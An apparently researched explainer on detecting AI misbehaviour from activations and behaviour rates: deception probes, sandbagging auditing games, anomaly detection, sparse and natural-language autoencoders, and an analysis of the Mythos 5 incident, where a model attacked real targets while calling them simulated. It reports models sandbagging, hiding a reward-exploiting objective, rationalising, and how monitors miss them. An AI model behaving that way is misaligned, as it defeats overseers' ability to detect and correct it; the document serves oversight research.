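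The same recipe gave mixed results when Natarajan and colleagues tested it on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset where the model had been told to lie in a game, but 0.518, close to chance, on deliberate underperformance. On one set of lies told under pressure it was 0.374, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. The choice of model may explain some of the difference from the 2025 result.

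Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained less than 3%. Training a probe with prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on the worst dataset from 0.374 to 0.697.

Across the ten datasets, the best single probe raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so an operator shouldn't expect to match it. They recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter and training a probe for each. This is sensible for known risks, but it doesn't provide a general alarm for deception.

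Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the examples, and the difficulty was in getting a probe trained on one kind of deception to work on another. The high scores could still be misleading, because a probe can separate two sets of examples by a difference other than deception.

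### When the probe learns the wrong cue

*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and lies about 12 geographical facts, using a small Qwen model. The probe then perfectly separated honest answers from lies in science and history. However, the lies in all three subjects used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this template rather than a general sign of lying.

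Other studies have separated the cue from what it stands for, and many probes failed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods. Some strongly tracked whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely its words were, because these had correlated with truth in the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts had similarly learned typical phrasing and trigger words. The probes were poor at telling malicious from harmless text once the researchers controlled for those patterns.

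The shop could make the same mistake. If all its examples of late refunds involve angry customers, its probe may learn to detect anger. To find out, the shop could test the probe on conversations with angry customers who have valid claims and polite customers whose orders are too old. A random sample of past conversations might contain too few of either to reveal the problem.

### Why good examples are scarce

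More examples would help, but the most serious behaviour is rare and hard to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. The paper compares a poker player who bluffs with an opossum that plays dead. Both mislead an observer, but the opossum acts on instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may similarly be producing a conditioned response rather than trying to create a false belief.

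Another difficulty is that a model told to role-play a deceiver may simply be following instructions. The 2025 probe's training examples came from this kind of role-play. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a false answer may be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the reliably labelled examples needed to show that a detector works.

Examples for a deception probe can be hard to label. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model wrote that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic could not establish whether the model believed this. Someone building a probe would not know whether to label that transcript honest or deceptive.

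In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better labels. They found that many existing models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, so they made 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the chain of thought. They tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on these models and on 31 publicly available models prompted to lie. Prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. Even so, they concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

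### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, reports a test of whether people could use such tools to find a hidden problem. The test set two teams against each other. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by deliberately failing a safety test.

One team trained five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could add odd habits to any of the models to confuse the investigators, who had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes trained in much the same way as the 2025 probe.

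The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed the problem in Cedar and flagged all three harmless models. In a second phase, they could also train the models, which often reveals hidden abilities. They got two of the five right. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

The probes had detected Cedar. Its probe scores were higher than those of a harmless comparison model on many tests. Its transcripts contained nothing suspicious because the other team had trained it to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. But the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

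The investigators had good reasons for doubt. The probes reacted strongly to double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options, habits that the other team had given to both Oak and a harmless model called Baobab. The investigators could see that these habits were causing the high scores but had no clean way to correct for them. A third model, Maple, looked suspicious because they had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when they used a larger, more varied set.

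In one check that worked well, the investigators told each model to underperform and looked at whether its probe score rose. Oak's score did not, so they disregarded that probe. This kept them from treating a low score as a sign of innocence, though it did not help them catch Oak.

The games suggest that probes can detect something that careful reading misses, but they can't show how often, because the main game had only five models and one team of investigators. Smith and colleagues would hesitate to call the hidden behaviour strategic, since it was a trained response to a missing password. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

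### How a good score can hide a useless alarm

Many of these studies report AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks examples. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and a probe that ranks well can still perform badly at any threshold that is practical for the operator.

Suppose a probe scores 8% of harmless transcripts higher than every harmful one, and the other 92% lower than every harmful one. Its AUROC is 0.92. But if the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 5%, it has to set the threshold above every harmful transcript's score, so the probe catches none of them.

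Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 harmful cases. At thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, two versions of the monitor gave about 19% and 20%. The test had slightly fewer harmful cases than Gao had required in advance, so the exact figures are uncertain. Monitors that combined activations with visible text did better in two other settings, detecting 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% threshold.

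False alarms accumulate across checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For an agent that takes 2,000 actions, even a 0.1% rate per action gives an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. Operators should therefore measure the false alarm rate for what a person reviews, such as a whole task, rather than for each action.

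They also need enough harmless examples to set the threshold. A simple method is to set it at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. The chance that the true false-positive rate is still above a target α is then at most

(1 − α)^m

To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, an operator needs 59 harmless tasks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so Gao declined to set a threshold. A target of 0.1% needs about 3,000 tasks, and one in a million needs about 3 million. When serious failures are as rare as those discussed earlier, it may be impossible to set a threshold with confidence, even for a very good probe. Meeting the target also doesn't show how many failures the probe catches, because a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms can miss every failure.

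### Measuring how unusual an activation is

Anomaly detection does not need harmful examples. The operator collects activations from runs it trusts, describes their normal range and measures how far each new run falls outside it. Applying this method to a model's internals to catch unexpected behaviour is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

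Here μ is the average of the trusted activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies and how much each pair of components varies together. The formula measures how far a new activation h is from the average, counting a deviation as larger in directions where the trusted data vary little.

Suppose again that a model has only two activations. In trusted runs, each has an average of 5 and a variance of 4, and they usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3.2. One new run has activations (8, 8) and another has (8, 2). Each value is 3 away from its average, so the two runs are equally far from (5, 5) on an ordinary graph.

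D² is 2.5 for (8, 8) and 22.5 for (8, 2). In the second run, one activation has gone up while the other has gone down, which almost never happens in the trusted data. If those data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 29% of normal runs would be at least as unusual as (8, 8), but only about one in 77,000 as unusual as (8, 2). An alarm set to flag 1% of normal runs would have a threshold of about 9.2 and would flag only the (8, 2) run.

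A real model has thousands of activations, and estimating how every pair varies together takes a lot of data. Some detectors therefore use only the variance of each activation and ignore the covariances. In this example, these detectors would give both runs a D² of 4.5 and fail to distinguish them.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the shortcut within each layer, then combines the results from all layers with a method that accounts for how they vary together. It monitors every layer because the signs of a hidden trigger appear at different depths in different models, around the middle in Llama-3 but late in Gemma-2. An operator that monitored only one layer could lose the signal after switching models.

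### Unusual but harmless, harmful but ordinary

An anomaly detector measures how unfamiliar something is, not how harmful it is. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the practical effect of this difference in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a classifier that rates conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added a Mahalanobis score to the guard model's own score. In each case, they set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, harmless conversations.

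| Unfamiliar failure | Caught by guard model alone | Caught with Mahalanobis score added |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour towards the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to get round safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

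The added score helped with every kind of failure, and the average rose from 31% to 38%. (The paper's headline figures of 39% and 45% include a set of familiar failures.) Adding anomaly detectors to the smallest guard model also made it at least as good as one 20 times its size. Anomaly detection is therefore an improvement that takes little compute, but it left three of the seven kinds of failure almost undetected.

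False alarms were much more common than the 1% target suggests. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own but 98.4% of them with the Mahalanobis score. At that rate, a language used in one transcript in a thousand would give the company with 10 million transcripts a day about 9,800 false flags a day, on top of roughly 100,000 from familiar conversations.

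Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. This is a practical fix once the operator has identified a pattern as harmless. But every new language, product or type of customer may cause another burst of flags, and someone has to check each flagged conversation before adding it to the reference data.

Harmful activity can also look ordinary. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of one guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling behaviour fell near the same line, so measuring how far they were from normal added little. The shop's late refunds would probably look ordinary too, since the agent is using its usual tool and tone to refund an amount it often pays.

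The reference data may contain the failure. Suppose the shop collects its "normal" conversations after the agent has started making late refunds, and 10% of them include one. If the shop sets the threshold to flag 1% of the reference data, the alarm can catch at most one in ten of those refunds, however distinctive their activations are. Including the failure in the reference data also shifts the average and widens the normal range. An operator therefore needs trusted data from before the problem began, but may not know when that was.

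### Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the method on models with a known fault. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

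On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly so. Elsewhere, the results varied widely, as the average AUROC across detectors shows:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The sentiment result is the most worrying, because both models had learned the faulty behaviour and the average detector was still no better than chance. The population result is harder to interpret because the easy and hard questions happened to have very different proportions of "true" answers, although this did not stop the detectors from working on Mistral. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

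Trying several detectors may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that methods based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Methods that estimated how much each part of the model influenced the answer were more independent but worse overall. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

Their experiment also shows how easily a test can make a detector look better than it is. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, so the detectors could succeed by recognising the name. When the researchers added more names, performance fell on most tasks, sometimes sharply.

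*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares each step of an agent's run with steps from successful runs, and scores the run by its most unusual step. This can flag a silent failure, in which the agent misses its goal without producing an error. But the faulty step in the test data tended to come near the end of the run, so a method that used only position could also locate it well. The score may also rise with the length of the run, since a longer run has more chances to include an unusual step. Operators should compare such a detector with a simple rule based on length or position before paying for access to activations.

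Johnston and colleagues think anomaly detection may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones. An operator could use the anomaly scores to decide which transcripts a language model or a person reads next, where a false alarm does little harm. It should also keep part of its random sample, because a failure that the detector scores as normal will otherwise stay at the bottom of the reading order.

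## Explaining what a model's internal states mean

A high anomaly score gives a reviewer a reason to read a transcript, but it doesn't show what the model was representing when it wrote it. A probe scores one property chosen in advance. Investigators often have more open-ended questions after an incident. For example, Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Mythos 5 had registered that its targets were real while it was writing that they were simulated.

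Saying that a model represents something means only that its activations carry information about it in a form the model can use. Researchers have built tools that translate activations into labels, diagrams, sentences or single words. All of these tools lose some information and can add errors, which leaves an interpretability gap between the activations and their translations.

### Splitting activations into features

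A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as the sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Here h is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant, and e is the error. Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern. Researchers call the patterns features. A dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has activations, but almost all the f values are zero at any one token, which is why the method is called sparse.

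Building and using a sparse autoencoder takes four steps:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations from one layer.
2. They train a small network to convert each activation into f values and back again. The training penalises both large errors and the use of many features at once.
3. For each feature, a person or a language model reads the passages where it was strongest and writes a label, such as "refund requests".
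4. An investigator runs a suspicious transcript through the model and sees which labelled features are active at each token.

Suppose again that a model has only two activations per token. The autoencoder's dictionary contains three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The autoencoder might describe the activation (4, 3.5) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4), plus an error of (1, −0.5). If the third direction is labeled "customer complaint", the investigator sees a strong complaint feature and nothing else. The error's squared length is only about 4% of the activation's, but the model could be using the error to track an order's age, and the investigator would not see it.

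The error also reduces the performance of real models. In 2024, OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with approximations from a dictionary of 16 million features, and the model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The dictionary can also lack the feature an investigator needs, because it mostly captures patterns that were common in its training text. A larger dictionary can split features. It might replace one refund feature with separate ones for clothes, electronics and furniture, and someone who watches only one of them would miss the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, discusses both problems. Labels are also uncertain, because whoever writes them sees only some of the passages that activate the feature.

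Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, and many concern grammar or other details irrelevant to safety. Averaging the model's activations over a whole turn before decomposing them into features reduces the amount to read but hides where in the turn a feature appeared.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers using sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The result is good evidence against using a sparse autoencoder when an operator already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. It is weaker evidence against using one early in an investigation, when nobody yet knows which property to train a probe for.

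### Tracing how a model reached an answer

A feature can be active without influencing what the model does next. Circuit tracing tries to find the features that did influence an answer, and how. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed their version on an 18-layer language model, and a companion study applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers replace some of the model's hard-to-read components with a substitute network made of labelled features.
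2. They run one prompt and add the errors back in, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the final answer.
4. They remove weak links, group similar features and draw the rest as an attribution graph.
5. They change a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

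Adding the errors back makes the output exact but does not explain it. If much of the influence on an answer passes through the error terms, a large part of the graph is unlabelled. This version of the method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model drew on at each point, so it can't explain why the model used those tokens.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the model a simple sum with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. From the transcript alone, a reviewer could not tell whether the model had misread the tool's result or ignored it. An attribution graph showed that the model had already worked out the answer while reading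 the question. A feature for numbers ending in 91 then outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

That graph explained a single short answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its 2025 work, says that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours per 50 words, a transcript of 100,000 words would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The summary also says that some of what researchers see may come from the tools rather than the model. In the companion study, the researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An investigator can therefore trace only a few important moments, and may find no readable circuit at any of them.

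### Turning an activation into sentences

A more recent tool produces text that an investigator can read directly. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that uses three copies of a language model:

1. The original model reads a text, and software saves the activation at one token.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives that activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
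3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at reconstructing a model's activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The NLAs' descriptions therefore failed to capture 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

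A good score also doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because the training rewards only the reconstruction. Before this training, the verbaliser learns what a description looks like from examples in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading a passage must be "thinking about". The researchers acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases. An NLA could therefore describe an activation in terms of plans and reasons partly because its training examples did.

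NLA descriptions sometimes contain invented details. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more often right about a passage's theme than about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. More training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

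An investigator can check the transcript to detect an invented quotation, but not an invented motive. The researchers measured accuracy only for claims about the text, so it is uncertain whether recurring claims about a model's reasoning are as reliable. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may draw conclusions that the original model did not.

Researchers can test a description by editing it, changing the model's activations to match, and checking whether the model's behavior changes. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations.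 Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random change did.

This is much better evidence than a plausible description alone, because it shows that the described information affected the answer. But the effect was fragile. Small details of the prompt changed how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers did not see the original behaviour in the public version of the model.

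### Scoring single words

Other new tools produce scores for words instead of sentences. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. It uses the average effect of a small change in an activation h on the activations in the final layer:

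J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers many positions in a thousand sample texts. Multiplying a new activation by J converts it to the form the final layer uses, and the model's own output step then scores every token in its vocabulary.

The highest-scoring words can reveal something the model has not written. They included "fake" and "fictional" in a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

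The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that a single token can express. The template lens, which Anthropic used in its analysis of the incidents, compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word. To build a template for "perhaps", for example, researchers collect many passages containing the word and average the activations just before each use. They then measure how closely a new activation resembles that average.

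*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of the lens that first subtracts the average over all the passages, leaving only the part specific to each concept. It also adjusts for activations that usually vary together, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Because the templates are fixed in advance, the lens can't detect a concept that isn't on its list. An earlier list of 12,800 concepts covered only 10.8% of the paper's fill-in-the-blank questions, so the researchers built one with 87,157. Coverage would be better for common words, because those questions concerned concepts that take several tokens to write.

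A list of words also lacks grammar, so a high score for "real" could mean that the model represents its target as real, is considering and rejecting that idea, or is judging how realistic a simulation is. Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the Jacobian lens, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less so for confirming them. The reviewer expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

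### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can test these tools fairly by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training documents included an invented University of Oxford study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing this.

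Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it using methods that included sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data and did not identify the objective.

This was a success, but the training data contained much of the answer. Anthropic says the interpretability tools that worked in its earlier experiments did so by leading the investigator back to that data. In a real case, the relevant documents might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular documents responsible.

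In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as the investigators and a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the reward-model bias that connected them.

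A success rate of 12% to 15% could still be useful, because AI agents can repeat an investigation. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be between 72% and 80%. The operator would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need another method to identify the right one. If the attempts tended to fail for the same reason, repeating them would help less.

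The NLA also had an advantage in the game that it would lack in a real investigation, because the researchers applied it to a layer where earlier work had already found signs of reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included some of the specific biases but not the idea connecting them. Someone who didn't know which layer to examine could have read many accurate descriptions and missed the motive. When agents could search only the documents from the model's initial training, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

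The Jacobian lens revealed "reward" and "bias" in a similar model. The reviewer was impressed but cautioned that this kind of deliberate training may keep its narrow subject active in the model's internal states, which would make a planted objective easier to find than one that arose by accident.

NLAs have also helped researchers diagnose a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model started using it. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka, an obvious but misleading clue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and they confirmed it when they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

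### What Mythos 5's activations showed

Anthropic had no planted answer to check against when it analysed the attack by Claude Mythos 5. It used the template lens and an NLA to look for signs that the model's activations did not match its claims that it was in a simulation.

| Tool | What Anthropic measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens | Token positions with raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps", in sentences calling the environment simulated | 11.6% | 8.2% in a matched control |
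| NLA | Actions that mentioned a simulated environment but had a "this is real" signal in the descriptions | 44 of 234 (19%) | None reported |
| NLA | Follow-up answers calling the environment simulated and the actions harmless, but with stable signs of rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None reported for Mythos 5 |

The template lens result suggests that the model had doubts it did not write down, since the sentences contained no hedging. But the difference from the control is small. If the control is a fair comparison, about seven in ten of the raised positions would have occurred anyway (8.2 / 11.6 ≈ 0.71). The lens also can't show what the model was unsure about. A model might be confident that it is in a simulation but unsure whether its next command will work.

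The "this is real" signals are more specific. In one case, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page from Stripe, an online payment company, but according to the NLA's description, a real Stripe page had loaded. Anthropic counted a signal only if the nearby text neither contained the word "real" nor questioned whether the environment was real, so the NLA could not simply have been repeating that text.

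Such a description still has at least two explanations. The model may have registered that the page was real while writing that it was not, or its activations may have represented the details of the page and the verbaliser may have concluded from them that the page was real. The second explanation is plausible because a verbaliser starts as a copy of a model and sees one activation without the rest of the transcript, so it could judge the evidence as the separate copies of Mythos 5 did when they saw each tool result on its own. Those copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system, while the model in the incident clearly did so in only 1% of its actions.

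Anthropic could help distinguish these explanations by running the same NLA on exercises that were simulated but looked equally realistic. If "this is real" appeared in about 19% of those actions too, the signal would be weak evidence of what Mythos 5 had registered during the attack. A much lower rate would make the result more convincing, although the difference could still come from the pages and systems the model saw.

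The signs of rationalisation came from the model's answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions. Anthropic ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted a signal as stable if at least three runs each contained ten or more tokens with signs of rationalisation. Some of the NLA's descriptions had the model "building a justification for continuing".

Repeating the analysis removes many random errors. If each of the five runs had an independent 10% chance of wrongly meeting the ten-token condition, fewer than 1% of answers would wrongly meet it three or more times. But all five runs use the same activations and the same verbaliser, so if the verbaliser consistently describes ordinary argument as rationalisation, all five are likely to repeat the error.

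Anthropic gives a harmless explanation of this kind. In these answers, the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task. "Building a justification for continuing" may therefore describe only the visible text rather than a hidden motive.

The internal research model provides a comparison, but it doesn't resolve the question. Anthropic found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack real targets but then continued with its task. It found no reliable signal in answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. We would expect this difference if the model was rationalising, but we would also expect it under the harmless explanation, because an answer that ends the task contains no argument for continuing.

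A more informative control would use answers that correctly argue for continuing, such as when the test really is sealed. If the NLA produced just as many signals for those answers, it would be detecting the form of the argument rather than whether the model believed it.

Anthropic considers the activation results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives more weight to a finding when both tools point to similar concepts, as they did here. This is reasonable, but both tools read activations from the same model and may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated sources would be. Anthropic says it has more confidence in written reasoning and follow-up answers, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That experience is useful, but it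 did not prevent the mistaken diagnosis in July.

Other attempts to explain misbehaviour from activations have a similar problem. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (Peiris, 2026) examines the evidence Anthropic published about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, using directions labelled as emotions, sparse autoencoder features and descriptions of activations. Peiris identifies two hypotheses that fit the published results, and notes that Anthropic did not report results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Using every tool on the same episode would make it easier to see where their results differ.

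### Live alarms or tools for investigation

NLAs take too much compute to use as a general alarm. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and serious incidents often involve long ones. Even 50 descriptions per transcript would add up to 250 billion tokens a day for the company with 10 million transcripts a day.

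Reading only some of the tokens creates the same sampling problem as reading only some of the transcripts. Suppose a transcript has 5,000 tokens and the descriptions of 50 of them contain a warning sign. A random sample of 50 tokens would miss every warning sign about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

This kind of sampling caused misses when the researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They used the NLA to describe 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description showed suspicion. On one test of destructive actions while coding, the NLA found suspicion in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote about it. On the blackmail test, the NLA found suspicion less often than the model wrote about it. The sample often missed the few sentences in which the model raised the possibility, and the descriptions of nearby tokens did not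 mention it. If none of the sampled descriptions show suspicion, that is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

The measure is more useful for comparing groups of transcripts. It detected suspicion in less than 1% of a sample of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The measured rate generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose when they changed the model's activations to increase its awareness of being tested. The researchers warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean the model thought it was being tested 20% of the time. An operator could use it to decide which of two tests a model finds more realistic, but not whether a particular response was sincere.

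Word lenses take much less computation. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, explains that fitting the Jacobian lens takes one backward calculation through the model for each activation in a layer, repeated for each sample text. Fitting the lens to a 397-billion-parameter model took the engineer's team about an hour on eight high-end chips, using only four texts. Once the lens is fitted, checking an activation for a few chosen words takes little more computation than a linear probe.

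Accuracy is the main obstacle to using these tools as live alarms. If hidden doubt was present at every token position in the simulation sentences, the template lens result from Mythos 5 implies that an alarm for it would flag 11.6% of positions with doubt and 8.2% of positions without it. If 1% of positions contained hidden doubt, about 1.4% of flagged positions would contain it, barely more than the 1% base rate. Combining many positions might improve accuracy, but Anthropic did not test the lens as an alarm.

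One early test of the Jacobian lens as a detector was also inconclusive. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a reader reported using the lens on a small Qwen model to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a baseline using only the transcript's words scored 0.690. This lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the lens may have detected little beyond what was already clear from the text.

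These tools are currently most useful after a monitor or a person has flagged a case. An investigator can use them to form a hypothesis about what the model was responding to, then test it by editing the transcript, changing the activations or searching the training data. If the hypothesis holds up, an operator with enough labelled examples can train a probe, which runs faster than these tools, to watch for the same signal in live traffic.

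Without precautions, investigators can find apparent evidence for almost any theory. If they check 1,000 unrelated features and each has a 1% chance of looking suspicious by accident, about ten will. Investigators should therefore decide before looking which words or features would support their theory, and run the same search on comparable transcripts without the failure.

Operators also need to prepare for incidents by keeping old versions of the model so that they can recompute activations. Training an NLA also takes time. The main stage for Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs seem to work well on closely related versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. A developer may therefore be able to train one in advance and reuse it after minor updates.

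If the online shop wanted to know why its agent described late refunds as goodwill gestures, it would have to ask the developer to examine the model's activations. The shop could get a more useful answer sooner by replaying the conversations with the 30-day rule stated more clearly and counting how many late refunds the agent still made.

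## Detecting gradual or partial changes in behaviour

Counting how often an agent does something can reveal a failure that no single transcript shows. Suppose the online shop's agent normally issues a wrongful refund in 0.1% of conversations, and one day the rate rises to 0.2%. Each wrongful refund looks like those staff have seen before, so the shop has to track the rate to notice the change.

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Results arrive one at a time, and an alarm should sound soon after their pattern changes but rarely before. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should use such alarms, as manufacturers do in quality control, to detect shifts in hallucination rates, refusals and fairness.

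### The CUSUM rule

The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)))

Here x_t is the result of check t, p₀ is the probability of that result when the agent is normal, and p₁ is its probability after the change. The logarithm is natural. The alarm sounds when S_t passes a chosen limit.

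In the shop, a wrongful refund adds log(0.002/0.001), or about 0.693, to the score. Any other conversation subtracts about 0.001, so it takes about 690 of them to cancel out one wrongful refund. The score keeps falling back to zero at the normal rate of one wrongful refund in 1,000 conversations, but climbs if the rate rises to one in 500.

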